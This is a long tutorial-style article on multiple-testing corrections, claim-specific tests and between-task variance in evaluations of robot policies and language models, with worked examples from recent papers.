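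The significance test compared one trained model with and without the steering on two simulated tasks. Each task had 150 pairs of episodes, three for each of 50 starting configurations. When the robot had to lift a peg upright, it succeeded 136 times with steering and 120 times without. The outcomes differed in 28 pairs, 22 in favour of steering and 6 against, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0037. When the robot had to put a can and a banana on a plate, it succeeded 107 times with steering and 84 times without. The pairs with different outcomes split 43 to 20 in favour of steering, for a p-value of 0.0052. Both p-values are well below Holm's thresholds for two tests, 0.025 and 0.05, so both results remain significant after correction.

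A reader can calculate how many tasks with no sign of an effect could be added before a result loses significance. The peg result has the smallest p-value, 0.0037, which must be at or below 0.05/m, where m is the total number of tests. Since 0.05/0.0037 is about 13.5, the result remains significant with up to 13 tests, or 11 more tasks. The can-and-banana result has the second-smallest p-value, which must be at or below 0.05/(m − 1). It remains significant with up to ten tests, or eight more tasks.

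These figures treat the 150 pairs as independent, although each configuration appears three times. Zheng and colleagues therefore also ran a permutation test on whole configurations, which repeatedly swaps the "with steering" and "without steering" labels at random and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. The p-values rise to 0.0119 and 0.0165, which leaves room for only two further tasks before the correction removes the result.

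| | Lift the peg | Can and banana on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in favour of steering / against | 22 / 6 | 43 / 20 |
| p-value from the 150 pairs | 0.0037 | 0.0052 |
| Further tasks without an effect it can bear | 11 | 8 |
| p-value from the 50 configurations | 0.0119 | 0.0165 |
| Further tasks without an effect it can bear | 2 | 2 |

A third such task would make both results non-significant. The family would have five tests, so the first threshold would be 0.01. The peg's p-value of 0.0119 exceeds that, so Holm's procedure would stop before it reached the can and banana.

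The evaluation by Zheng and colleagues also has five tasks, including these two. Steering raised the success rate on the other three by 6 to about 11 points, so it probably helped there too, and the worst case is unlikely. But they report no paired tests for those three. They describe the two tested tasks as representative, but one had the largest gain among the short tasks and the other had the largest among the long ones. Paired tests on all five tasks would be more convincing than a wide margin on two.

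### What robot papers correct for

A correction covers only the tests that researchers include in the family. In robotics papers, the family often includes tests of several methods or outcome measures, but not separate tests for each task. In *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (2026), the family consists of 21 comparisons between one way of training a two-armed controller and three alternatives, on seven measures each. After Holm's procedure, all remain significant except one difference in control energy, which has an adjusted p-value of 0.162. The study used 64 settings of the physical constraints, but these don't add to the number of tests because every comparison averages over them.

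Researchers can also divide one paper's tests into several families. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests planning programs in simulated households, applies Holm's procedure separately to 24 main comparisons and to 4 comparisons that remove or change parts of the method. The smallest p-value must be at or below 0.0021 in the larger family and 0.0125 in the smaller one. This division can be sensible because the two families answer different questions. But the 5% limit then applies to each family separately, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the paper can approach 10%.

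Researchers can also run tests in a fixed order, which needs no stricter threshold. They list the tests in advance, run each at the full significance level and stop at the first failure. A false alarm can occur only if they reach a test with no real effect behind it and pass it by chance, so the family-wise error rate is no higher than for a single test. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) used this method to examine whether execution feedback improves a VLA policy. The policy with feedback passed the first test, on success rate. In the next test, safety cost fell by 0.391 on average, but the 95% interval included zero (−1.211 to 0.278), so the sequence stopped. A later comparison, with a different reference policy, showed a fall of 0.688 with an interval from −1.329 to −0.077. The paper marks this comparison as "not tested", but because its interval excludes zero, the researchers could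 have claimed a safety benefit if they had placed it before the failed test.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, avoids the problem by making no comparisons on individual tasks. It runs only ten episodes per task, too few to judge a single task, and reports results over all tasks together.

The Toyota Research Institute's study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, corrects for the number of policy pairs compared but not for the number of tasks. On 16 simulated tasks, the team compared three policies: one trained on a single task, one trained broadly, and one trained broadly and then fine-tuned on the task. Bonferroni's correction for the three pairs sets the threshold for each at 0.0167. The team applies this correction separately to each task and states that it does not control the error rate across the tasks in one plot. Correcting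 for all 48 comparisons would have lowered the threshold to about 0.001, and the team considered thresholds that low too strict. For claims about overall performance, it combines the episodes from all the tasks.

The chance of a false difference is therefore at most 5% on any one task, but across 16 independent tasks it could be as high as 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. A difference on a single task picked from such a plot may therefore be due to chance. The overall pattern is much harder to attribute to chance. If fine-tuned and single-task policies were equally good everywhere, 16 tests at 0.0167 would produce about 0.27 false differences on average. The team found four differences under ordinary conditions and eleven when it deliberately changed the conditions, ten of which favoured the fine-tuned policies.

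The study has evidence beyond the p-value for one of its unfavourable results. On a task that involved turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy did significantly worse than the single-task policy. In 89 of the fine-tuned policy's 200 episodes, the robot never left its starting pose. The result is therefore unlikely to be a false alarm, whether or not the p-value is corrected for the number of tasks.

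In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) asked whether policies that refine random noise into a motion over several steps could do it in one step, which is faster. They tested six policies on four kitchen tasks with a real arm, running 100 pairs of episodes per policy and task. For each policy separately, they used Holm's procedure to correct for testing on four tasks. Three of the 24 differences were significant, with two favouring several steps and one favouring a single step.

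Even here, the count depends on which tests are grouped into a family. One of the three differences is in how often π0.5 closed an oven, which was 87 times out of 100 with several steps and 74 with one. The reported p-value is 0.0023. The only split of pairs with different outcomes that fits these numbers is 15 to 2, which gives 0.00235. If all 24 tests formed one family, this p-value would be the third smallest and would narrowly miss its threshold of 0.05/22, or 0.00227.

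In simulation, Sujit and colleagues used Bonferroni's correction within each suite of ten LIBERO tasks. For FLOWER, one of the smaller VLA models, three tasks showed a significant advantage for several steps over one before the correction, and none did afterwards. Chance could explain much of this, since 40 tests at the 0.05 level can produce two false alarms on average. But the advantage was clearer on LIBERO+, a version of the benchmark with altered scenes and about five times as many episodes per task. On its long tasks, FLOWER succeeded in 72.0% of episodes with several steps and 59.3% with one. So at least some of the differences that the correction removed were probably real, but 50 episodes per task were too few to show them at the stricter threshold.

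## Which claim is tested decides whether to correct

On task A, the filter cut collisions from 14 in 50 episodes to 4 in 50. The result was significant, but it lost significance when the engineers added tasks B and C, where the filter made almost no difference, and corrected for three tests. Many people find this absurd because the 100 episodes on task A are unchanged, and they don't see why also testing task C should weaken the evidence about task A.

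### The case against routine correction

The epidemiologist Rothman made this objection in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). If a treatment has no effect, a test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, however many tests the researcher runs. More tests produce more false alarms in total, but they don't make any single test less reliable. If the filter is useless, the chance of a result as extreme as the one on task A is 1.7%, whether or not the filter is also tested on task C.

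Rothman also objected that routine correction assumes chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe. He thought this undermines empirical science, which looks for regularities in nature, and makes researchers miss real effects. In the filter example, if the true collision rates on task A are 28% and 8%, a z test with 50 episodes per condition has about a 77% chance of reaching significance at 0.05. A Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to about 62% for three tests and 46% for ten.

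Perneger (1998) illustrated the objection with a medical example in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*. A doctor finds that a patient has too few red blood cells. If she had also ordered a platelet count, the correction might require her to call the same red-cell result normal. Perneger added that missing an effect is as much an error as raising a false alarm. For example, a doctor who used a correction to dismiss a blood marker of heart damage would send a heart-attack patient home untreated.

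This matters a lot when a team is testing a robot for harm. Suppose the team checks whether a faster version of a policy causes more collisions, and finds an increase on one of ten tasks, with a p-value of 0.02. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, so the team could report "no significant increase in collisions". The correction makes it harder to claim an effect, which can put people at risk when the effect is a hazard.

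### What the correction protects

The standard defence of the correction is that it protects people from false claims. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) describes its purpose as preventing wrong conclusions and calls the methods underused in medical research. A team that tests ten tasks will usually put the significant results in the abstract, so false alarms are more likely to appear there than tasks without a significant result.

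Rothman and Perneger both argued that the correction concerns only the uninteresting hypothesis that nothing has any effect anywhere. In a review of a later article, the statistician Goeman (2022) considers this argument a misunderstanding. He uses a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link to acne. If no colour causes acne, uncorrected tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false claim. If two colours do cause it, the chance is still 60%, because the other 18 have no effect. A correction that controls the family-wise error rate keeps this chance at 5% or below in both cases.

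Perneger also complained that a corrected analysis is like a laboratory report stating only that some of 20 results are abnormal. Andrew Frane replied that this criticism applies to a single overall test. Bonferroni's correction gives a separate verdict on each result, so the engineers learn which task passed.

Perneger conceded that correction is appropriate in two cases, which cover much of robot evaluation. The first is when researchers repeat the same test in many subgroups without a prior reason to expect different effects, which is close to testing one filter on ten tasks. The second is repeated decisions, such as when a factory checks a sample of light bulbs from each lot and rejects the lot if too many are defective. If the factory drew 20 samples from one lot and rejected it whenever any sample failed, it would reject far too many good lots. Likewise, engineers who install a filter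 if it passes on any of ten tasks will install a useless one about 22% of the time.

### Matching the correction to the claim

Rubin (2021), a social psychologist, proposed that the claim being tested should determine whether researchers correct for multiple tests. They should correct if one significant result out of several is enough to support the claim, but don't need to if the claim requires every result to be significant. Rubin also considers correction unnecessary when each result supports its own separate claim, because researchers shouldn't worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking". In *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), he calls automatic correction for multiple tests a ritual.

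The dispute is mainly about separate claims. Goeman objects that Rubin's rule violates basic logic. Under this rule, the engineers could use their data to claim that the filter works on task A (p = 0.017), but not that it works on at least one of the three tasks (corrected p = 0.052), even though the first claim implies the second.

The contradiction disappears if the engineers named task A before the experiment. "It works on at least one task" then follows from the claim about task A and can be false only if that claim is false, so the 5% error rate covers both. But if the engineers would have announced a success on any of the three tasks, "it works on task A" means "it works on the task that came out best". They had three chances to make such a claim, so the correction should account for all three.

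Rubin's position is most convincing when a different person uses each result. John Tukey, a pioneer of multiple testing, accepted uncorrected tests for diagnosing diabetes, because a doctor's decision about one patient doesn't depend on the other blood samples in the laboratory that day. Similarly, if a test house checks ten robots for ten customers, one task per robot, the customer who needs bowls put on plates has no reason to care about the other nine results. But a manufacturer that advertises its filter with the best of the ten results does need the correction. Goeman himself allows that uncorrected tests might be defensible if a study presents all its results side by side with equal emphasis. A table of ten tasks with ten confidence intervals can meet that condition, but not an abstract that mentions only one of the tasks.

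### Which tests belong to the family

If a correction is needed, researchers have to decide which tests to count. Perneger asked whether they should include tests they never published, tests in their other papers, or every test they have run in their lives. He found no statistical theory that answers this, and he predicted that cynical researchers would publish one p-value at a time to avoid the correction. A robotics team could do the same by writing a separate paper about each task.

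A workable rule is to include in the family every test that could by itself have led the team to make the claim. For "the filter prevents collisions on some household task", that means every task on which the team would have reported a success, even if it dropped the task or reported it in a separate paper. If the claim is only that the filter makes the robot "safer", and the team would also have accepted fewer hard contacts or near misses as evidence, tests of those outcomes belong too. Tests of other filters don't, because their results couldn't support a claim about this one.

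Sujit and colleagues corrected for four kitchen tasks per policy, which by this rule suits a claim about one policy chosen in advance. Claiming that at least one of their six policies benefits from several refinement steps requires correcting for all 24 tests.

This rule's weakness is that it depends on what the team would have reported, which outsiders can't observe. A team that saw the result on task A first could say it had cared about task A all along. The simplest protection is a dated plan containing the exact claim.

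### Shrinking the estimates instead

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009; journal version 2012) propose changing the estimates instead of making the threshold stricter. They think a true effect is almost never exactly zero, at least in social science, so they worry less about false alarms than about getting an effect's direction or size badly wrong.

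They use a multilevel model, which treats the true effects on the different tasks as draws from one common distribution. The estimate for each task is then a weighted average of that task's own result and the mean over all tasks:

shrunk estimate = (y/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

Here y is the task's estimate, s is its standard error, μ is the mean effect over the tasks, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks. An estimate moves a long way towards the mean if it is noisy or if the true effects barely differ between tasks.

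The filter's estimated benefits are 20 points on task A, 2 on task B and −2 on task C, and the standard error on task A is about 7.4 points. The table gives the shrunk estimate for task A under three assumptions about τ, with intervals that allow for the uncertainty in the mean.

| Assumed variation between tasks (τ) | Estimated benefit on task A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7 points | −2 to 16 |
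| 5 points | 11 points | 0 to 21 |
| 9 points | 15 points | 2 to 27 |

The three results suggest a τ of about 9 points, but the verdict depends on τ, and three tasks are far too few to estimate it well.

This approach answers the opening objection better than Bonferroni's correction does. Running a test on task C can't by itself change the evidence about task A, but the result of that test can, if the two tasks are alike. If the filter did nothing on a similar task, its measured benefit on task A was probably due in part to chance. If tasks B and C had both shown large benefits, the mean would be higher, and including them in the model would strengthen the evidence of a benefit on task A instead of weakening it.

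Gelman and colleagues tested the multilevel model on simulated data based on a study of test coaching in eight schools. The true effects varied little compared with the noise. In 1,000 simulations, the usual uncorrected comparisons between schools produced at least one significant difference 47% of the time, and only 63% of all the significant differences were in the right direction. The multilevel model produced at least one 5% of the time, and 89% of its significant differences were in the right direction, but it found far fewer of them.

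Multilevel modelling can also detect effects that are no longer significant after Bonferroni's correction. In a programme for premature babies at eight sites, seven site effects were significant before the correction and five after it. When Gelman and colleagues split the babies by birth weight, four of the Bonferroni intervals included zero, while none of the multilevel intervals came close to it.

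However, the model requires exchangeable tasks, meaning nobody has a prior reason to expect a larger effect on one than on another. Robot tasks often fail this condition. For example, a filter that slows the arm near obstacles should help more in a crowded drawer than on an empty table. Gelman and colleagues say the model should include such knowledge, but admit that this can be difficult. They also accept an ordinary correction where true effects are close to zero. For the claim that attractive parents have more daughters, they count 20 possible comparisons, so the corrected threshold is 0.0025, and the p-value of 0.015 is well above it.

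Shrinkage has another drawback for safety. If a policy rarely collides on nine tasks but often collides on the tenth, a simple multilevel model pulls the tenth estimate towards the safe ones. This improves the estimates on average, but it lowers the estimated collision rate on the task that safety reviewers most need to find.

A multilevel model also doesn't protect every comparison in a study. *Generics in science communication* (2026) cites the journal version of Gelman and colleagues' article to justify making no correction, and describes partial pooling over participants and the scientific conclusions in the study. Partial pooling shrinks only the effects modeled as coming from a common distribution. A robotics team that pools over starting scenes but estimates the filter's effect on each of ten tasks separately still has ten unprotected comparisons.

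### Five claims about the same three tasks

The table shows five claims tested on the same 300 episodes. "Works" means that the filter reduces collisions, so a significant result counts only if it favours the filter.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Procedure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter works on task A, named beforehand | It doesn't work on task A | One test at 0.05 | p = 0.017, supported |
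| It works on at least one task | It works on none of the three | Smallest p-value times 3 | p = 0.052, not supported |
| It works on at least two tasks | It works on one task at most | Second-smallest p-value times 2 | p = 1.0, not supported |
| It works on every task | It fails to work on at least one | Every test at 0.05 | largest p = 1.0, not supported |
| It works on average over the three tasks | The average benefit is zero | One test of the average | p = 0.11, not supported |

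The test for "every task" is called an intersection-union test. It needs no correction, because the engineers make the claim only if all three tests pass. If the claim is false, the filter doesn't work on at least one task, and the test on that task has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake. Adding a task only adds another test that must pass, so it can't raise this 5% limit.

The loosest safe threshold for each test is 0.05, even though several false alarms in a row are unlikely. The filter might work on two tasks and fail on the third, in which case a single false alarm is enough to produce the false claim.

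The claim that a filter works on at least two of three tasks calls for a partial conjunction test, a method that Benjamini and Heller described in 2008. A false claim is most likely when the filter works on exactly one task, because a false positive on either of the other two is then enough to produce it, so the researcher corrects for two tests. In general, to claim an effect on at least r of n tasks, the researcher multiplies the r-th smallest p-value by n − r + 1. With r = 1 this is Bonferroni's correction, and with r = n every task must pass an uncorrected test. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) also covers p-values built with Simes' method, which is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni's.

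The three estimated benefits have a mean of 6.7 points with a standard error of 4.2 points, so the ratio is 1.6 and the p-value is about 0.11. Testing the average involves only one test, however many tasks go into it.

In the variant where the filter cut collisions on task B from 15 to 2, the second-smallest p-value is 0.0174. Doubling it gives 0.035, so the engineers could claim that the filter works on at least two of the three tasks. The average benefit would be about 15 points, with a p-value of about 0.0003, but a clear average benefit doesn't rule out no benefit, or even harm, on one task. The claim that the filter works on every task would still fail because task C had one more collision with the filter than without it.

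### Ten tasks without a violation

The intersection-union test is especially useful for a safety claim about the worst task. Suppose a policy completes 50 episodes on each of ten tasks without a safety violation. For a single task, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%, because a policy with that rate would complete 50 independent episodes without a violation only 5% of the time.

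The engineers can claim with 95% confidence that no task in the set has a violation rate above 5.8%, without correcting for testing ten tasks. If the claim were false, at least one task would have a higher rate, and that task would have had less than a 5% chance of 50 clean episodes. The chance of clean results on all ten tasks can't exceed that, however the results on different tasks depend on one another.

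An unnecessary Bonferroni correction would test each task at the 0.005 level and weaken the claim to "no task exceeds 10.1%". To get back to 5.8%, the engineers would have to run 89 episodes per task instead of 50. If one of the ten tasks has a single violation, they still don't need a correction, but the claim becomes "no task exceeds 9.1%", which is the upper limit for that task.

Evaluators need to correct for multiple comparisons if they pick out the best task. If all ten tasks had a true violation rate of 5.8%, there would be a 40% chance that at least one had no violations in 50 episodes. Reporting only that task, with an upper limit of 5.8% on its violation rate, would repeat the mistake of reporting only the task where a filter worked best.

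The engineers could also use all 500 clean episodes to claim that the average violation rate over the ten tasks is at most 0.6%. A policy with a rate of 5.8% on one task and zero on the other nine would satisfy this claim, so the average can make a policy sound much safer than it is on its worst task. Both claims concern only the ten tested tasks.

### A three-task comparison with an unnecessary correction

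Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, used a Bonferroni correction for a claim about every task. Their paper is mainly about STEP, a sequential test that lets an evaluator check the results after each pair of episodes and stop once the evidence is strong enough. STEP limits the total chance of a false alarm over all these checks, whereas with an ordinary test each extra check adds to it.

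One experiment compared two versions of an open-source robot policy, Octo-Small and Octo-Base, on three simulated tasks. Each policy had 500 episodes per task, but STEP would have needed only some of them.

| Task | Success rate, Octo-Base | Success rate, Octo-Small | Episodes per policy until STEP stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the spoon on the towel | 8.4% | 38.6% | 36 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 40.0% | 56.4% | 131 |
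| Stack the cubes | 0.0% | 3.0% | 225 |

Snyder and colleagues' null hypothesis is that Octo-Small fails to beat Octo-Base on at least one of the three tasks. They tested each task at the 0.01 level, and all three tests favoured Octo-Small. They then added the three levels and reported the combined result at 0.03.

That null hypothesis didn't require the correction. If it is true, Octo-Small is no better on at least one task, and the test on that task had at most a 1% chance of favouring it by mistake. They could claim that Octo-Small is better on every task only if all three tests favoured it, so the chance of making that claim by mistake was already at most 1%. Their conclusion is correct, and the evidence for it is stronger than they reported.

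If an error rate of 0.03 was acceptable, each test could have run at 0.03 and stopped earlier. In Abraham Wald's classic sequential test, the evidence needed to stop grows roughly with the logarithm of one over the error rate. If STEP behaves similarly, testing at 0.03 would have saved about a quarter of the 392 episodes per policy. The verdict would have been the same. With all 500 episodes per policy, the largest of the three one-sided p-values from Fisher's test is about 0.00003, for stacking the cubes.

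The correction would have been useful if STEP had reached no decision on one of the tasks, such as stacking the cubes, where Octo-Small succeeded only 15 times in 500. Snyder and colleagues could not then have claimed that Octo-Small was better on every task, but they would probably have wanted to report that it was better on the other two. With three tests at 0.01, the chance of making any false statement about an individual task is at most 0.03. They present the correction as a simple illustration and note that they are essentially testing three separate hypotheses, which suits claims about individual tasks better than the null hypothesis they wrote down.

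## How variation between tasks limits a general claim

In the variant of the filter example with a strong result on task B, the average benefit over the three tasks was about 15 percentage points (p ≈ 0.0003). That result would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 150 tests.

But that p-value concerns only tasks A, B and C. Someone who wants to know whether the filter reduces collisions in household work has three observations (benefits of 20, 26 and −2 points) and can't tell whether a fourth task would look more like B or more like C. A test that counts each task as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.23. Corrections for multiple tests don't help, because they address chance variation in the episodes, while the uncertainty here comes from which tasks the engineers happened to choose.

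### Two sources of error in an average

Suppose engineers draw T tasks at random from a large task population. They run n episodes with the filter and n without it on each task, then average the benefits. The result can differ from the filter's true average benefit over the population because the episodes were lucky or because the tasks were. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error, has one term for each:

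variance of the average effect = τ²/T + σ²/(Tn)

As before, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks, so τ² is the between-task variance. The episode variance, σ², is the chance variation in a single pair of episodes, one with the filter and one without. Running more episodes per task increases n, which shrinks only the second term, so the engineers can shrink the first term only by testing more tasks.

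In the original three-task example, where the filter hardly helped on tasks B and C, σ² is about 2,600 squared points. The three results suggest a τ of about 9 points, so τ² is about 81. The table shows the formula's results for these values.

| Tasks | Episodes per task and condition | Between-task term | Episode term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 27 | 17.3 | 6.7 points |
| 3 | 500 | 27 | 1.7 | 5.4 points |
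| 3 | unlimited | 27 | 0 | 5.2 points |
| 30 | 5 | 2.7 | 17.3 | 4.5 points |
| 30 | 50 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 points |

Running ten times as many episodes on the same three tasks lowers the standard error only from 6.7 to 5.4 points, and no number of episodes on those tasks can bring it below 5.2. Spreading the original number of episodes over 30 tasks lowers the standard error more.

Ignoring the between-task term also produces false positives. Suppose the filter's average benefit over the whole population is zero, because it helps on some tasks and does as much harm on others, with a τ of 9 points. A test at the 0.05 level that accounts only for episode noise will then detect an average effect about 22% of the time with 50 episodes per task and condition. With 500 episodes, this rises to about 63%, because more episodes reduce the episode noise but not the variation between tasks. Using a threshold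 of 0.005, the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, only lowers the rate with 500 episodes to about 49%. Adding tasks doesn't lower these rates unless the analysis includes the between-task term, because the calculated error and the real error shrink at the same pace.

Most of these results are correct about the tested tasks, where the filter did have an effect on average. They become false alarms when someone uses them to support a claim about tasks in general.

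### The three tasks analysed in two ways

The simplest analysis of the original example combines all the episodes. The robot collided in 29 of 150 episodes without the filter (19.3%) and in 19 of 150 with it (12.7%). The pooled estimate is a reduction of 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 15 points and a z-test p-value of about 0.12.

The other analysis treats each task as one observation. The benefits of 20, 2 and −2 points also average 6.7, but their standard deviation is 11.7 points. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 6.8 points, so the average is only about 0.99 standard errors above zero. Because a standard deviation based on three numbers is very uncertain, the engineers compare this ratio with a t distribution with two degrees of freedom (the number of tasks minus one), which requires much stronger evidence than the z test. The p-value is about 0.43, and the 95%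 interval runs from −22 to 36 points.

Neither result is significant. The pooled analysis tests whether the filter reduced collisions on these three tasks taken together, while the analysis by task tests whether it would reduce them on average across the population that the tasks came from. Three tasks provide very little evidence about that average.

With two degrees of freedom, the average has to be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant. Even if the filter had exactly the same true benefit on all three tasks, episode noise alone would produce a standard error of about 4.2 points, so the observed average would typically have to reach about 18 points. If the engineers knew from earlier work that τ is about 9 points, they could use the standard error of 6.7 points with the ordinary multiplier of 1.96, and the interval would shrink to about −6 to 20 points.

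### The fixed-effect fallacy, from words to AI models

Psychologists have had this problem with the words they test people on. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964. Suppose people are equally good at some task, such as spelling, with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter tests a group on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another uses different words and finds that people do significantly better on the verbs. Each experimenter can repeat the study with new participants and get the same result, because the words stay the same, but both are wrong about nouns and verbs in general.

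The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named this mistake in a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A fixed effect is one that researchers treat as the same throughout the population, or whose tested values are the only ones they care about. A random effect varies across the population, and the tested values are only a sample. Ball and colleagues give the example of the colour of an experimenter's socks. Nobody thinks it affects the result, so nobody repeats a study with different socks. The fallacy is to make the same assumption about something that does affect the result.

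In robot evaluation, most researchers treat starting scenes as random. They vary the position of a bowl, for example, because they want to know how the policy performs across many positions, not just in one. But if they average over a few tasks and count only the episodes when they compute the error, they treat the tasks as fixed.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that the usual tests produced false positives, in extreme cases, at least ten times as often as intended. They also tested a remedy called min F′, which combines a test that treats people as the sample with one that treats words as the sample. Min F′ was very conservative when the words differed little from one another, so it would have missed real effects. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, instead recommends multilevel models, which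 estimate variation between people and between words in one analysis.

Such a model has to let the filter's effect vary between tasks, which statisticians call a random slope. A model that lets only the difficulty vary (a random intercept) still assumes that the filter helps equally on every task. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, proposes a model for comparing language models in which some subjects and questions are harder than others, but the gap between two language models is the same in every subject. That is reasonable for comparing them on a fixed exam, but for a claim about new subjects it omits the most important variation, which is how the gap changes from subject to subject.

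Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extended Clark's argument to psychology as a whole. Psychologists usually state their theories in words and test them with statistics, and Yarkoni argues that a test is valid only if it closely matches the theory as worded. "The filter makes household robots safer" covers countless tasks, homes and robots, but a Fisher's test on 100 episodes with a bowl matches a much narrower statement.

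Ball and colleagues found the same problem in AI evaluation when they asked GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI, to count words in lists. With lists of 20 items, each either "mango" or "peach", it counted the mangoes correctly in 48.2% of 500 trials. Slightly rewording the question raised this to 76.2%, while keeping the original wording but changing the listed words to "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. The usual 95% margin of error for 500 trials is about 4 points. They note that this is a lower bound, because it accounts only for variation in the random order of the list.

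Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four language models on question answering in several languages. A model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages, but only about 0.7 to 1.5 points, on average, when they repeated the test within one language. The gap between two models also varied by language. Clarus-7B scored about 20 points higher than TowerInstruct-7B in Hindi and 9 points higher in Arabic, but 6 points lower in German and 4 in Chinese. The standard errors of these gaps were at most 1.5 points, so two teams that each tested one language could have reached opposite conclusions, both statistically significant.

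### When tasks count as a random sample

Treating tasks as random is easiest to defend when someone drew them at random. For example, a manufacturer could list 200 jobs it sells a household robot to do and have a computer pick 20 at random. The formula then applies directly, and the general claim covers the 200 jobs on the list.

Sometimes the tested tasks are the whole population. If a factory robot has three jobs and the engineers test all three, the choice of tasks adds no error, and the pooled analysis is right even if the effects differ a lot. If the engineers instead draw T tasks at random from a list of N, the between-task term is multiplied by 1 − T/N. With eight of ten jobs tested, a fifth of it remains.

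Most robotics teams choose their tasks by hand. They pick tasks that fit on the lab table and that the policy can already do fairly well, and for a safety measure they may pick ones where the hazard is easy to stage. This can bias the average, and adding more tasks chosen the same way doesn't correct the bias. The width of an interval that treats hand-picked tasks as random is therefore the minimum uncertainty a reader should accept for a general claim, and the true uncertainty may be much larger.

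Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, where exam questions came in related groups, the correct standard error of a model's average score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the standard error calculated as if every question were independent. If the standard error were too small by a factor of 2.1, a test at the 0.05 level would give a false positive about 35% of the time. Many robot benchmarks contain near-duplicate tasks. For example, RoboTwin's 50 tasks include shaking a bottle and shaking a bottle horizontally, as well as stacking two bowls and stacking three.

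*There is no generalizability crisis* (Lakens, Tunç and Tunç, 2022) argues against Yarkoni that nobody can sample from the full set of ways to measure a psychological concept, because nobody can define that set. This objection is weaker for robots, because a manufacturer can write down what its product is for, but it does apply to a claim as loose as "household work". *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) takes a milder view than Yarkoni and recommends gradual steps, including meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies.

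*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues, more fundamentally, that generality comes from a theory of what the observed cases have in common, and that observations in many settings can't replace one. Engineers often have such a theory about a safety filter. If the filter works by slowing the arm near obstacles that the camera can see, it should help in a crowded drawer but do nothing about an object hidden behind the gripper. This prediction is far more informative than an average over unexplained tasks, and it shows engineers where to look for failures. But they still have to test it on tasks where it could turn out wrong, and those tests need the same statistics.

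### Resampling whole tasks

The t test assumes that the effects on different tasks roughly follow a bell curve. With many tasks, researchers can avoid this assumption by using a resampling method called the bootstrap. They draw new sets of tasks from the tested ones, which stand in for the population of tasks.

Many VLA models plan a batch of motions, often 50 at a time, and the robot carries out a fixed number of them before it checks its camera again. *ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a selector that chooses this number each time. The paper tests it with π0.5 on all 50 RoboTwin tasks, with 40 episodes per task and method, half in clean scenes and half in randomized ones. The success rate rose from 56.7% to 63.5% with the selector.

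Their resampling works as follows:

1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50 tested tasks, with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For every task drawn, keep all its results together: both methods, and both clean and randomized scenes.
3. Compute the average gain over the 50 drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

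The interval runs from 3.75 to 9.95 points, well above zero, so the selector would probably also help on average over a larger population of similar tasks.

Results varied widely around the average, from a gain of 40 points on putting a can in a basket to a loss of 22.5 points on opening a microwave. Performance improved on 32 tasks, stayed the same on nine and got worse on nine. A team that had tested only one of the 50 tasks, chosen at random, would have had a 36% chance of seeing no improvement.

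Episode noise explains many of these differences, because 40 episodes per method is a small sample. The 50 gains have a standard deviation of about 11.4 points, and noise alone would produce about 9.4 if the episodes with and without the selector were independent. The remaining variation corresponds to a τ of about 6.4 points. If the true effects followed a bell curve, the selector would worsen results on about one task in seven. Both τ and this share are probably underestimates, because the two methods ran in identical scenes in 62 of the 100 combinations of task and scene type. Identical scenes usually reduce the noise in the difference between methods, so real differences between tasks would account for more of the spread.

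With so many tasks, allowing for the variation between them widens the interval only a little. An interval based only on episode noise would run from about 4.2 to 9.4 points, not much narrower than the one Huang and colleagues report. They also calculated an interval of 5.08 to 10.08 points by resampling episodes instead of tasks. That interval covers only the episodes with identical scenes, where the gain was 7.58 points, so we can't tell from the two published intervals how much the choice of method matters.

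For a different model, GR00T N1.5, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance by either method. On 24 pick-and-place tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the selector raised the success rate from 43.25% to 44.92%, with 14 tasks improving and 9 getting worse. A t interval calculated from the 24 published gains runs from about −2 to 5 points. The published rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per task both with and without the selector. With that many episodes, episode noise alone would give about the same interval. The data therefore don't establish an average benefit even on the 24 tested tasks, let alone on similar ones.

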